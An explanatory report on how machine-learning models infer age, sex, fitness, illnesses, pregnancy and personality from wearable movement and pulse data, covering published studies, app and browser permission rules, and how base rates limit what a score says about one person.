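# Inferring health, fitness and demographic traits from accelerometer and heart-rate data: privacy and bias

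## What wearables record and how models learn from it

Wearables are small computers worn on the body, mostly as watches, wristbands or rings. They record movement and pulse through much of the day and night, and software turns the recordings into step counts, sleep charts and fitness scores. The recordings also reflect the wearer's age, sex, body mass, fitness and health. A machine-learning model, a program that finds statistical patterns in examples, can estimate these traits even if the wearer has never disclosed them. Computer scientists call this trait inference. It also applies to phones, because nearly every phone contains the same kind of motion sensor as a watch.

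### The sensors

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes at right angles to each other, and its readings include the effect of gravity. *Device Orientation and Motion* (2026), a W3C draft standard for web browsers, gives the example of a phone lying face up on a table, which reads 0, 0 and 9.8 metres per second squared. Tilting the phone shifts some of the 9.8 to the other two axes, so an accelerometer registers posture as well as movement.

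The sampling rate is the number of readings per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Apps on Apple devices can usually request at least 100 Hz, according to Apple's *Getting raw accelerometer events*. That is ample for walking, where the feet land about twice a second. It is also enough for a good accelerometer to record the body's very slight recoil at each heartbeat when the wearer sits still. Physiologists call the resulting trace a ballistocardiogram.

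Photoplethysmography (PPG) is the optical method behind the flickering green light on the back of a watch. The light enters the skin, blood absorbs part of it, and a detector measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes more blood into the small vessels, so the returning light dips once per beat. The timing of the dips gives the pulse, and their shape depends partly on the state of the arteries.

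An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, typically sampling it at several hundred hertz. It needs electrodes on both sides of the heart, so the wearer has to touch the watch with a finger of the other hand and hold still for about half a minute. A watch can therefore record PPG all day without the wearer noticing, but it needs the wearer's cooperation to record an ECG.

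In *Wearable Accelerometer Foundation Models for Health via Knowledge Distillation*, Abbaspourazad, Mishra and colleagues at Apple (2024) used the two passive sensors together. Their data were about 20 million one-minute recordings from some 172,000 Apple Watch owners who had joined a research study. Each recording has three accelerometer channels and four optical ones, sampled at 64 or 256 Hz while the wearer was barely moving.

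### From signal to measurement

Most people see only the numbers that software derives from these waveforms, and some of these numbers involve much more guesswork than others.

Steps are the simplest measure to compute. The software combines acceleration along the three axes into one overall strength, filters out slow drift and fast jitter, and counts the regular peaks that remain. It also uses these peaks to measure gait, calculating cadence from the time between them and asymmetry from differences between left and right steps. Estimating step length and walking speed also requires a model of how the body moves, often with the wearer's height as an input.

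Heart rate is the number of pulse waves per minute. Resting heart rate is the heart rate during periods when the accelerometer shows little or no movement, though manufacturers choose those periods differently. Heart rate variability is how much the time between beats varies. If three successive intervals last 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the average heart rate is about 74 beats a minute, and the intervals change by +50 and −60 milliseconds. One common measure of variability is the square root of the average squared change, which here is about 55 milliseconds. A missed or false beat in the optical signal distorts variability far more than it distorts the average rate.

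VO2max, the standard measure of fitness, is the largest amount of oxygen a person can use during hard exercise, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. A laboratory measures it with a breathing mask while the person runs or cycles to exhaustion. A watch estimates it by comparing heart rate with speed on a brisk walk or run and extrapolating to a maximum, since a fitter person's heart beats more slowly at the same pace. The calculation commonly includes the age, sex and weight that the wearer entered during set-up. The watch's fitness score then depends partly on those entries, so a model that infers age from the score is partly recovering the age the wearer entered.

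Derived measurements also form large datasets. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released records from 11,894 participants in a Stanford heart study, with each day laid out as a grid of 19 measurements by 1,440 minutes. VO2max appears too rarely to fit the grid, so they supply it separately. They also had to deal with an ambiguity in Apple's health records, which do not show whether a stretch without steps means that the person sat still or that the watch was on its charger.

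### How a model learns

In supervised (or labelled) training, a model receives recordings paired with the right answers, such as each wearer's age. It makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the error a little smaller. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a usable model. The answers are harder to collect than the recordings, because watches produce recordings by the million, but somebody has to ask each wearer about illnesses or obtain a medical record.

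Self-supervised learning avoids this by creating the training task from the recording itself, without labels for age, sex or disease. Abbaspourazad and colleagues cut each minute of PPG into 192 slices of about a third of a second, hid 80% of them, and trained a model to reconstruct the hidden slices from the remaining 38. To do this well, the model has to learn regularities such as the rhythm of the beats and the typical shape of a wave. In a variant called contrastive learning, they made two distorted copies of each minute and trained the model to match copies of the same minute and distinguish them from copies of other minutes.

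The researchers keep the embedding from this training, which is the list of numbers into which the model compresses a stretch of sensor data. In the Apple study, a minute of accelerometer data at 64 Hz contains 11,520 readings, and its embedding has 256 numbers. No single number represents heart rate or age. Recordings that resemble each other in ways that mattered for the training have similar embeddings. A model that has learned this way from very large amounts of wearable data, and that others can reuse for many predictions, is called a wearable foundation model.

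Abbaspourazad and colleagues then trained a second model to produce embeddings from accelerometer data alone that were close to the PPG embeddings of the same minute. For people the model had not been trained on, the accelerometer embedding identified the matching PPG embedding from a pool of thousands 99.2% of the time. This matters for privacy because it shows that accelerometer data also contains information about the pulse. The match could rest largely on the timing of heartbeats, so it does not show that an accelerometer captures everything the optical sensor does.

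Researchers find out what an embedding contains by using a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a trait from the embedding. They freeze the foundation model's weights, compute embeddings for people whose age or illnesses they know, fit the probe to those embeddings, and test it on other people. If the probe predicts the trait well, the embedding already contained that information, even though nobody had trained the model to find it. A failed probe is less conclusive, because a more complex one might have succeeded. Researchers can fit any number of probes to the same embedding, so the traits that someone might infer are not fixed when the watch records the data.

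### Scoring the predictions

For yes-or-no traits, most studies report the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the trait a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose a model scores six people for a heart condition that three of them have.

| Person | Score | Has the condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
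| B | 0.7 | yes |
| C | 0.6 | no |
| D | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 0.3 | no |
| F | 0.2 | no |

There are nine ways to pair a person who has the condition with one who does not. A and B each outrank all three healthy people, giving six correct pairs. D outranks E and F but not C, which adds two more. Eight correct pairs out of nine give an AUC of 0.89. Random guessing would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would not change it. An AUC of 0.89 therefore does not mean that B has an 89% chance of being ill, or that the model is right about 89% of people.

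Researchers usually score predictions of quantities such as age by the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between predicted and true values, ignoring sign. If three people are 30, 45 and 60 years old and the model predicts 34, 43 and 69, the errors are 4, 2 and 9 years, and the mean absolute error is 5 years. Whether that is good depends on how much ages vary in the group. Guessing 45 for everybody here would give a mean absolute error of 10 years, but in a group aged 42 to 48 the same guess would be off by at most 3 years.

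### Why movement data passed for harmless

An accelerometer outputs three columns of numbers, and it is harder to see what a stranger could learn from them than from a camera's images or a microphone's recordings. Engineers put accelerometers into phones to turn the screen upright, steady the camera and detect a shake, uses that people did not think of as surveillance. Even researchers have described accelerometer data as "not particularly sensitive" or "privacy preserving".

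Jacob Kröger and colleagues collected those two phrases in a 2019 review, aiming to refute them. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Privacy Implications of Accelerometer Data* summarises their evidence that accelerometer data alone may reveal a person's location, activities, health, body features, gender, age, personality traits and emotional state. The data may also make it possible to recognise individuals by the way they move and to reconstruct text typed on the device, including passwords. Kröger's earlier review, *Unexpected Inferences from Sensor Data*, made the wider point that people guard some sensors closely while others are "less protected and less worried about".

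The 2019 review lists possible inferences, but the evidence for some is stronger than for others. It draws on published experiments, commercial products and patent filings. An experiment can show that an inference works under the conditions tested. A product shows that somebody sells the inference, and a patent may show only that somebody hoped to make it. The list also combines results from different studies, so one ordinary recording does not necessarily reveal everything on it. Still, the review gives good reason not to judge a sensor by its official purpose, and it calls on regulators and engineers to consider every inference that current methods plausibly allow.

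### What apps and websites may read in 2026

Permission rules still largely follow the older view. On Apple's systems, an app that wants protected data must include a usage description, a sentence of explanation that the user sees with the access request. Apple's developer guide *Device sensors* requires one for the pedometer and for recorded motion, but not for live readings from the accelerometer or the gyroscope, which measures rotation. Apps need both a usage description and a special entitlement to access health records on the iPhone, including heart rate, according to Apple's *Resolving the Privacy-Sensitive Data App Rejection*. Apple warns developers that a large set of sensor samples, such as step counts, may be sensitive even when a single sample is not. Yet an app that reads the live accelerometer can count steps itself while it is running, without asking the user for permission.

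According to Google's list of permissions, an Android app must declare a permission to read sensors faster than 200 Hz. That permission has the protection level "normal", and Y-Security's *Android Platform APIs*, a guide for security testers, explains that the system grants such permissions automatically at installation, so the user is not asked. The threshold would not have hindered the Apple researchers, who reduced all their recordings to 64 Hz before training. Google's list of changes in Android 17, the 2026 version, contains nothing on motion sensors.

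Heart rate has stronger protection. Google tells developers that an app on a Wear OS watch needs the user's consent to read heart rate, and a different permission to read steps and distance. Samsung's software kit for its own watches requires the activity permission even for continuous accelerometer data, and an additional health permission for raw PPG and ECG, according to Samsung's *Permission request*. So the same type of sensor can be open to every app on a phone but closed by default on a watch, depending on whose software delivers the readings.

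Websites can also read a phone's motion sensors. The rules for this are older than the web's permission system, as Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* explained in 2022, and suddenly requiring consent would break existing sites. Safari on the iPhone still asks the user for permission. Chrome gained the ability to ask in July 2026, with Google's *Chrome 151* (2026), but Chromium's *Intent to Ship*, from June, kept "allow" as the default and left the change to "ask" for later. A reviewer of that notice remarked that Firefox's entry for the feature was seven years old and showed no activity. Brave switched the sensors off because sites can use them to track people without consent, as its staff wrote in Brave's *Device motion data (accelerometer/gyro) not available on Android*.

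The W3C draft of November 2026 would require express permission in every browser. It would also round acceleration to 0.1 metres per second squared. This rounding probably hides most of the recoil from a heartbeat, but it leaves a walking step plainly visible. The draft marks the permission rule as "at risk", meaning it could be dropped, because too few browsers pass the tests for it.

### Three questions to keep apart

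Researchers can measure how much a model can infer from movement and heart rate, and larger or better tests can change the answer. Whether the inference wrongs the wearer is a moral and legal question that accuracy doesn't settle. A correct guess that a woman is pregnant may intrude on her more than a wrong one, though a wrong guess can still lead to her losing a job. Unequal treatment is a separate problem, because even a model used with everyone's full consent may miss an illness more often in one group than in another, or use a trace of sex or race in the signal to reach a conclusion about something else.

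## How age, sex, fitness and illness are inferred from movement and pulse

If a fit person and an unfit person of the same build climb the same stairs at the same speed, their wrists move in much the same way, but the unfit person's heart beats faster and takes longer to settle afterward. A recording of both movement and pulse therefore contains information about the body that neither signal contains alone. Researchers at Cambridge trained a model on this relationship in 2020. Most later work, much of it from Apple, follows the same two steps. Researchers train a network on a task that needs no labels, then use a simple probe to predict traits from the network's embeddings.

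### Step2Heart: forecasting the pulse from the wrist

In *Self-supervised transfer learning of physiological representations from free-living wearable data*, Spathis, Perez-Pozuelo and colleagues (2020) developed the Cambridge model, Step2Heart, using recordings from about 1,700 members of the Fenland study, which covers 12,435 adults aged 35 to 65. Each of the 1,700 wore a movement sensor on the wrist and an electrical heart-rate sensor on the chest, day and night for a week. They also took a treadmill test in a clinic, from which the researchers estimated VO2max.

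The wrist sensor took 60 readings a second, which the researchers reduced to one summary every 15 seconds. Each summary gave the acceleration along each axis and two measures of how vigorously the wrist was moving. The summaries show the broad pattern of a day's movement, but they are too coarse to show single steps or the recoil from each heartbeat.

The researchers split each person's week into windows of 512 summaries, with each window lasting a little over two hours. They trained the network to use the movement in one window to predict the wearer's heart rate 15 seconds after the window ended. Its first layers detect short patterns, such as a burst of activity, and its later layers track the order of events. Nobody had to label the data, because the chest sensor measured the heart rates the network was trained to predict.

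A network can partly predict heart rate from movement by using the rule that people's hearts beat faster when they move. To do better, it has to account for the delay between movement and pulse, and for differences between people in how high the pulse climbs. It receives no information about who is wearing the sensor, so it can only infer these individual differences from the movement itself.

The researchers also changed how they scored the forecasts. Squared error alone pushes forecasts towards the middle of the range, but heart rates can drop below 50 beats a minute in sleep and exceed 180 in hard exercise. They added a quantile loss, which penalises errors unevenly. For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 9.5 for a forecast ten beats too low and 0.5 for one ten beats too high, so the average penalty is lowest when the true heart rate exceeds the forecast only one time in twenty. Adding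 such terms for five percentiles reduced the average error only slightly, from 6.9 to 6.8 beats a minute.

Those figures come from a version that also received the wearer's resting heart rate and the time. With movement data alone, the average error was 9.2 beats. Always guessing the population's average gave an error of 12.5, and guessing each person's own average gave 10.4.

### Traits from a week of wrist movement

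To test for traits, Spathis and colleagues used the output of the layer just before the network's forecast. They averaged this output over all of a person's windows to get one embedding per person, then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, for each trait. The tests covered 1,506 people with complete clinic data. About a fifth of them formed the test group, whose recordings the network had never seen. The researchers split every trait except sex at the median, so for age, the model predicted whether someone was older or younger than the median participant, not their exact age.

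The researchers compared Step2Heart with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder was of similar size and received the same kind of movement data, but it received no heart-rate data. Each AUC in the table is the best across the four levels of compression the researchers applied to the embeddings.

| Trait | Autoencoder, movement only | Step2Heart, movement and time | Step2Heart, with resting heart rate |
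|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Height | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.813 |
| Energy expenditure | 0.718 | 0.775 | 0.806 |
| Weight | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.774 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 0.612 | 0.682 | 0.694 |
| VO2max | 0.618 | 0.645 | 0.683 |
| Age | 0.595 | 0.669 | 0.676 |
| Resting heart rate | 0.558 | 0.627 | (an input) |

The middle version matters most for privacy. It was trained with heart rates but afterwards uses only movement and the time, so anyone who has such a model can apply it to people who have never worn a heart-rate sensor.

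The autoencoder, which learned from movement without heart rate, already predicted sex with an AUC of 0.90, so heart-rate training added little. Heart-rate training raised the AUC for age from 0.60 to 0.67 and for BMI from 0.61 to 0.68. With only about 300 people in the test group, an AUC near 0.67 is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction, and the gain on any single trait could be due to chance. However, all eight traits improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

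The scores for energy expenditure and height are less impressive than they look. The researchers calculated energy expenditure from heart rate and movement, so a model that predicts it from movement is partly recovering one of its inputs. Roughly five in six men and one in six women are taller than the median of a mixed group, so a model given only each person's sex would score about 0.83 on height. VO2max is a better test of what wrist movement can reveal, because its value came from a treadmill test. Step2Heart scored only 0.65 on it without the resting heart rate.

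It is uncertain why sex can be inferred so well from 15-second summaries. Arm length and gait may contribute, and so may differences in how the men and women in this group spent their days. If the inference depends heavily on daily routine, the score would fall among people with different routines.

### Matching two minutes from the same person

In *Large-Scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023), Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues at Apple used about 20 million one-minute PPG recordings from 141,207 Apple Watch owners and 3.7 million ECGs from 106,643. They trained one model for each signal by contrastive learning. Each model learned to match two different recordings from the same person, which could be months apart, rather than the usual two distorted copies of one recording.

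Suppose a batch contains two minutes from each of *n* people. The model turns every minute into an embedding and measures the similarity of two embeddings on a scale from −1 to 1. For one person's first minute, the loss is:

loss = −log [ exp(s₁/τ) ÷ ( exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ) ) ]

s₁ is the similarity to the same person's second minute, and s₂ to sₙ are the similarities to other people's minutes. The fraction is the probability of picking the same person's second minute from the *n* options, and the loss is zero when that probability is one. The 2023 paper leaves the matching pair out of the sum in the denominator, while Apple's later papers include it, as this formula does.

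The constant τ, called the temperature, was 0.04. With three people, if the similarity is 0.8 to the right partner and 0.6 and 0.5 to the two strangers, dividing by 0.04 gives 20, 15 and 12.5, and the exponential makes the first about 150 times as large as the second. The fraction is 0.99 and the loss is below 0.01. If both strangers were as similar as the right partner, the fraction would be a third and the loss 1.1. Training therefore pulls the embeddings of each person's minutes together and pushes other people's away. An extra term in the loss keeps the embeddings from crowding into one region.

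Posture, strap fit and momentary heart rate can all differ between two minutes of data from the same person, so they are of little use for matching those minutes. Arterial stiffness changes very slowly, and sex does not change. A network that learns to recognise people from their pulse will therefore tend to preserve such traits, even without labels for them. The effect on the probes was large.

| | PPG, two copies of one minute | PPG, two minutes from one person | ECG, two recordings from one person |
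|---|---|---|---|
| Age, average error in years | 6.60 | 3.19 | 6.33 |
| BMI, average error in kg/m² | 4.05 | 2.54 | 3.72 |
| Sex, AUC | 0.870 | 0.993 | 0.951 |

Abbaspourazad and colleagues found in 2024 that pairing by person roughly doubled a PPG model's error in reading the current heart rate, from 1.2 to 2.5 beats a minute. This supports the explanation above, because a model that keeps what is constant about a person loses some of what changes from moment to moment.

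The figures in the table average over all of a person's recordings, about 140 for a typical participant in the PPG data. Even from a single minute of PPG, the 2023 model estimated age with an average error of 4.3 years and scored 0.96 on predicting sex.

ECG did worse than PPG throughout, although doctors rely on it far more. Abbaspourazad and colleagues noticed that ECGs from the same person resemble each other more closely than PPG recordings from the same person. This makes the matching task easier, so the network may be able to solve it without learning much about the body. ECG may also contain less information about some of these traits.

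Apple's 2023 model scored 0.976 on age and Step2Heart scored 0.67, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Apple's model had to separate people over 50 from everyone else in a group that started at age 18. Step2Heart was tested on people in the Fenland study, who were all between 35 and 65, so many more of them were close to the dividing line.

### Why a pulse wave shows age, sex and weight

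Large arteries stiffen with age. Pulse waves travel faster along stiff walls, so the wave reflected from the lower body returns sooner. The second bump that often follows the main peak in a young person's PPG therefore tends to merge with that peak in older people. Heart rate variability also falls with age, because the nerves that speed up and slow down the heart respond less. A minute of PPG shows both the shape of the pulse wave and the timing of heartbeats, but Step2Heart's 15-second summaries show neither, which probably explains much of its weakness at predicting age.

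Women have smaller hearts on average, which pump less blood per beat and beat slightly faster. Women are also shorter on average, so the reflected pulse wave travels a shorter distance. Heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure and a higher resting heart rate, and the tissue under the sensor affects how light scatters back to the detector.

A fit person's heart beats more slowly on the stairs than an unfit person's because endurance exercise has increased the amount of blood it pumps per beat. Step2Heart's training uses this difference.

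Physiology makes these inferences plausible but does not show which features a network uses. A single embedding can encode the shape of the pulse wave, the hours when the wearer tends to sit still, and quirks of the watch.

### The heartbeat in a still wrist

The accelerometer can do nearly as well as the optical sensor if the wearer keeps still. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the aorta, and the body recoils slightly in the opposite direction, which the accelerometer can detect. Arm movement masks this recoil, but the 2024 study used only recordings from quiet periods.

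Before training, Abbaspourazad and colleagues filtered out slow changes in the signal, including the steady pull of gravity. They then rescaled each channel to the same spread within each minute of data. Their model could therefore make little use of posture or the raw strength of the recoil, and had to rely mainly on the signal's rhythm and shape.

They trained the accelerometer model by distillation, as a student that learns to reproduce the embeddings of the finished PPG model, its teacher. The loss had the same form as the one above, except that the correct match was now the teacher's embedding of the same minute. They kept the teacher fixed. When they trained both networks together instead, the student's error on heart rate rose from 1.2 to 2.4 beats a minute. They suspect that a teacher that can change drifts towards simpler embeddings, which are easier to match but contain less information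 for the student to learn.

This is the model behind the 99.2% success in matching the two sensors, which is a much easier task than recognising a person on another day. The probes are more relevant to trait inference. Using accelerometer data alone, they had an average error of 4.04 years for age and 2.48 for BMI, and an AUC of 0.99 for sex. The teacher helped, but most of the information was available from the accelerometer, since a model trained contrastively without any PPG had an age error of 4.96 years and an AUC of 0.98 for sex. The choice of training task mattered more. A model that learned by reconstructing hidden slices of accelerometer data had an age error of 7.73 years. The researchers suspect that the signal is too noisy for a model to learn much by reconstructing it.

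Two further results show that, once such a model exists, an outsider would need few labels and only a small network to use it. A probe on the distilled embeddings estimated heart rate with an error of 1.2 beats a minute when trained on all the usual labels, and 1.3 when trained on a thousandth of them. With the same cut in labels, the error of a network trained from scratch rose from 1.6 to 3.9. A student network about a fifth of the full size still outperformed the accelerometer models trained without a teacher, and a network that small could run on a watch.

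All of this applies to watches worn by people who are hardly moving. A phone on a table records no heartbeat, and finding out what one records in a pocket would take separate tests.

### Illnesses, medicines and smoking

The participants in Apple's study also answered questionnaires about past diagnoses, current medicines, drinking and smoking, and the researchers fitted a probe for each of 46 answers. In the 2023 study they compared the results with a baseline that used only age, sex, BMI, ethnicity and two heart-rate statistics, roughly what someone could guess from a person's profile and average pulse. The table compares that baseline with the 2023 PPG model and the 2024 accelerometer model. The 2024 test group was larger, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

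| Answer to predict (AUC) | Baseline | PPG | Accelerometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes antidepressants | 0.658 | 0.837 | 0.795 |
| Smokes | 0.704 | 0.853 | 0.810 |
| Takes beta-blockers | 0.685 | 0.801 | 0.759 |
| Has had depression | 0.673 | 0.756 | 0.740 |
| Has diabetes | 0.804 | 0.866 | 0.829 |
| Has high blood pressure | 0.770 | 0.819 | 0.798 |
| Has asthma | 0.618 | 0.650 | 0.634 |
| Has a new hip or knee | 0.849 | 0.853 | 0.844 |
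| Has had cancer | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| Has thyroid disease | 0.769 | 0.760 | 0.750 |

The gap between the baseline and the other columns is more informative than the scores themselves. The score of 0.80 for cancer, for example, is no better than the baseline. Cancer is more common in older people, so a model that infers age from the pulse will rank them higher without detecting a tumour. The same applies to hip and knee replacements. An insurer that already knows a customer's age would learn almost nothing new about either from the pulse.

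The gap is wide for antidepressants and smoking, so the waveform must contain information about them that the profile lacks. Nicotine raises the heart rate and narrows small blood vessels, and years of smoking stiffen the arteries. Many antidepressants alter heart rate or its variability. Antidepressant use was also easier to detect than depression, possibly in part because the questionnaire asked about current medicines but about depression at any point in a person's life. Someone who recovered ten years ago therefore counts as a case, even though their body may show no sign of the illness.

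Beta-blockers slow the heart and limit how far it speeds up, so their effects appear in heart-rate data. Diabetes gradually damages the walls of blood vessels and the nerves that regulate the heartbeat, which changes the shape of the pulse wave and makes its timing more regular.

People reported these conditions themselves, and some will have forgotten or misreported them. Such errors usually lower a score, so better records might show stronger signals than those in the table.

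### Pregnancy, infection and other changes

In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained an Apple model to detect both slow-changing traits, such as a history of smoking, and temporary conditions, such as pregnancy or infection. They used data from 161,855 people, consisting of 27 measurements that a watch and phone calculate from their sensor readings, including steps, walking speed, resting heart rate, overnight breathing rate and VO2max.

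The researchers represented each week of data as a grid of 168 hours by 27 measures, with a second set of 27 columns to mark which values were missing. Missing values are common. VO2max, for example, requires an outdoor workout and appears in only 16% of weeks. The researchers filled each gap with the average for all participants, which worked better than using the person's own average. They again used contrastive training, in which the model had to match two weeks from the same person after a random 23% of the hours had been removed.

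The embeddings were tested on 57 tasks: predicting age, sex, 47 questionnaire answers, and eight states that vary over time. The baseline used weekly averages and spreads of the 27 measures, plus age, sex and BMI for every task except predicting age and sex.

| Task | Baseline | Behaviour model | PPG model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, average error in years | 7.89 | 3.67 | 2.89 | 2.46 |
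| Sex, AUC | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Pregnancy, AUC | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
| Diabetes, AUC | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| Respiratory infection, AUC | 0.632 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.763 |
| Injury, AUC | 0.608 | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.688 |

The behaviour model's results for age and sex look somewhat better than they should, because the formulas for some of its 27 measures already include both. The PPG model works from the waveform, which isn't calculated from age or sex, and its age error was still below three years.

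Combining the two models improved predictions of pregnancy the most. PPG can pick up the increase in blood volume, the higher resting heart rate and the changes in heart rate variability that occur during pregnancy. Women also tend to walk differently and exercise less as pregnancy progresses, which appears in the behavioural data. The test used 430 pregnancies, with 24,225 other women under 50 for comparison. Erturk and colleagues counted every week from nine months before the birth to one month after it as a positive case. A single score over all those weeks does not show how early the model can detect a pregnancy. The timing matters for privacy because an employer or relative finding out in week eight raises different problems from finding out in week thirty. The dataset contained only pregnancies that ended in a birth, so the result does not extend to those that ended in miscarriage or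 abortion.

For diabetes, the researchers had better labels than questionnaire answers: laboratory measurements of HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. They counted 6.5% or more as diabetes. The pulse (PPG) model did as well alone as when combined with the model based on a week of steps and walking speeds.

Behavioural data was better than PPG for detecting infections and injuries, though neither score is high. An infection often raises the resting heart rate and keeps people in bed, but a hangover or a bad week at work can have the same effects. Behavioural data was also better for detecting beta-blocker use. The watch records PPG only a few times a day, while the hourly measurements show that the heart rate stays low all day.

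Sharing embeddings instead of the measurements can still expose much of the original data, and it is hard to tell in advance which parts. The researchers tested how much of the input a probe could recover from the embedding. The probe explained 94% of the variation in weekly resting heart rate, 93% in VO2max and 90% in body mass, but practically none in blood oxygen.

All of this research was done on volunteers who had consented, and the paper does not describe a feature of the watch. Erturk and colleagues write that inferring basic characteristics could help personalise health apps without asking users for detailed information. This is a problem for users who would rather not give that information.

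### From the bed to the hospital

Models published in 2026 extend these methods to other sensors and to many more diseases. In *BCG-FM*, Kjaer, Han and colleagues (2026) used a bed sensor instead of a wearable. They work for Eight Sleep, which sells a bed cover with a sensor strip that registers the recoil of each heartbeat through the night. They trained the model on recordings from 136,575 customers, pairing different nights from the same sleeper. In a separate group they had selected as healthy, the model's age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average. The bed cover has no optical sensor, so this result supports Apple's finding that mechanical recoil alone carries a great deal of information.

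The illness results were mixed. For diabetes, the model scored 0.85, against 0.79 from age, sex and BMI alone. Kjaer and colleagues compare this favourably with a figure of 0.789 for Apple's PPG model, but Apple's own 2023 results give 0.866, which is higher than their score. For irregular heartbeat, the model scored 0.46, no better than chance, although one would expect a heartbeat sensor to detect the condition. The labels came from a customer survey, and an irregular rhythm that comes and goes may not have occurred on the nights recorded.

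Nie, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyPPG*, looked for a much wider range of diseases. They trained a model to match ten-second stretches of PPG with simultaneous ECG, using almost 110,000 hours of recordings, and then tested it on 1,468 diagnoses in more than 15,000 emergency patients. The AUC was at least 0.70 for 307 diagnoses, 230 of which were not cardiovascular. It was 0.81 for dementia, 0.75 for chronic kidney failure and 0.72 for glaucoma.

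These three become much more common with age so, as with cancer, a model that can distinguish a patient of 80 from a patient of 30 will rank most people with dementia above most people without it. Kidney failure affects the pulse more directly, because it raises blood pressure and hardens the arteries. High potassium in the blood, for which the model reached 0.75, disturbs the heart's electrical activity. The 307 diagnoses therefore include some diseases that may leave their own trace in the pulse and others that the model may find mainly through age. The patients were in hospital, attached to monitors and often acutely ill. A watch worn at home by a healthy person produces a noisier signal, and any illness it could detect would be milder.

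### Personality

Zufferey, Humbert and colleagues studied whether activity-tracker data can also reveal personality (*Watch your Watch*, USENIX Security 2023). They gave trackers to more than 200 people for four months and had them complete a standard questionnaire that measures five broad personality traits. Data such as steps, heart rate and sleep helped to predict three of the five: openness to experience, extraversion, and neuroticism (the tendency to worry and feel distress). Step counts contributed most for extraversion and neuroticism, and heart rate for openness.

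Extraversion affects these signals less directly than age or diabetes does. Stiff arteries change the pulse wave of anyone who has them, but extraversion can affect step counts only through what people do, such as how often they go out. A postman and a night nurse may be equally sociable but have very different step counts. An inference based on habits may therefore work in one group of a few hundred volunteers and fail in another where people have different jobs.

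## What a prediction score says about one person

A trait can be predictable across a population but uncertain for each person in it. Height predicts sex well because men are taller on average, but someone who is 172 centimetres tall could be a man or a woman. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks people. What a prediction means for one wearer also depends on the base rate (the share of the population with the trait) and on the threshold at which somebody acts on the score.

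For a few traits, the distinction hardly matters. Apple's behaviour model has an AUC of 0.999 for sex. In a group that is half women, a model with that AUC can typically classify nearly 99 people in 100 correctly. Apple's best result for age is an average error of 2.46 years, which would put the estimates for about nine people in ten within five years of their true age. Most other traits are rarer and harder to predict.

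### Pregnancy among 10,000 women

The best pregnancy model that Erturk and colleagues tested, which combined pulse and behaviour, had an AUC of 0.921. Suppose a company applies it to 10,000 women, 2% of whom are pregnant. Suppose also that the scores of the 200 pregnant women and of the 9,800 others each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the two curves are equally wide. The AUC then fixes the distance between the two averages:

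AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here d is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.921 gives a d of about 2.0. If the company accepts false alarms for 10% of the women who are not pregnant, its threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above their average. The threshold is then about 0.72 standard deviations below the average for pregnant women, and 76% of pregnant women score above it.

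The model therefore flags 152 pregnant women and 980 others, so a flagged woman has about a 13% chance of being pregnant. Odds give the same result. Before the score is known, the odds of pregnancy are 1 to 49. A pregnant woman is 7.6 times as likely as another woman to score above the threshold, so a flag raises the odds to 7.6 to 49.

A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable but misses more pregnancies.

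| False alarms accepted | Pregnancies found, of 200 | Women flagged wrongly | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 186 | 2,940 | 6% |
| 10% | 152 | 980 | 13% |
| 1% | 74 | 98 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 10 | 73% |

The bottom row is the least reliable because it depends on the extreme ends of the curves, where real scores often depart from a normal distribution.

The 13% is also an average over everyone flagged. Under the same assumptions, a woman who scores just above the threshold has a 3% to 4% chance of being pregnant, while one who scores three standard deviations above the non-pregnant average has about a 53% chance. A company that sees the scores therefore knows more about some women than one that sees only who was flagged.

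Base rates differ between groups, which changes how often a flag is right. In the test data, 0.4% of weeks from women over 33 counted as pregnant, against 2.5% of weeks from women aged 29 to 33. With a false alarm rate of 10% again, a flag would be right about 3% of the time for the older women and 14% of the time for the younger ones, even though the model's AUC was higher for the older women (0.925, against 0.883).

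The model scores each week separately, so a company that ran it all year would give every woman 52 chances of a false alarm. If the errors were independent from week to week, the model would flag almost everyone at least once. The errors probably aren't independent, since a woman with a naturally high resting heart rate has a high rate every week. Comparing each woman with her own earlier weeks might remove many of these errors, but the published AUC does not measure how well that would work.

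### When 13% is enough

There are 980 false alarms and 152 correct flags, so acting on every flag is worthwhile if the benefit of one correct flag outweighs the harm of about 6.4 false alarms. Whether it does depends on how the flags are used and whom the errors harm.

For advertising, it is enough that 13% of the flagged women are pregnant, because a wasted advert costs the shop almost nothing. Sending pram adverts to the 1,132 flagged women would reach 152 who are pregnant, compared with about 23 if the shop picked 1,132 women at random.

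Screening can also work when only 13% of flagged patients are pregnant, provided that a cheap and accurate test follows. A clinic that wanted to avoid prescribing a drug that is harmful in pregnancy could offer flagged patients a urine test, and would find one pregnancy for every seven or eight tests. It could not assume that unflagged patients were not pregnant, however, because the model misses 48 of the 200 pregnancies, and asking every patient would be simpler.

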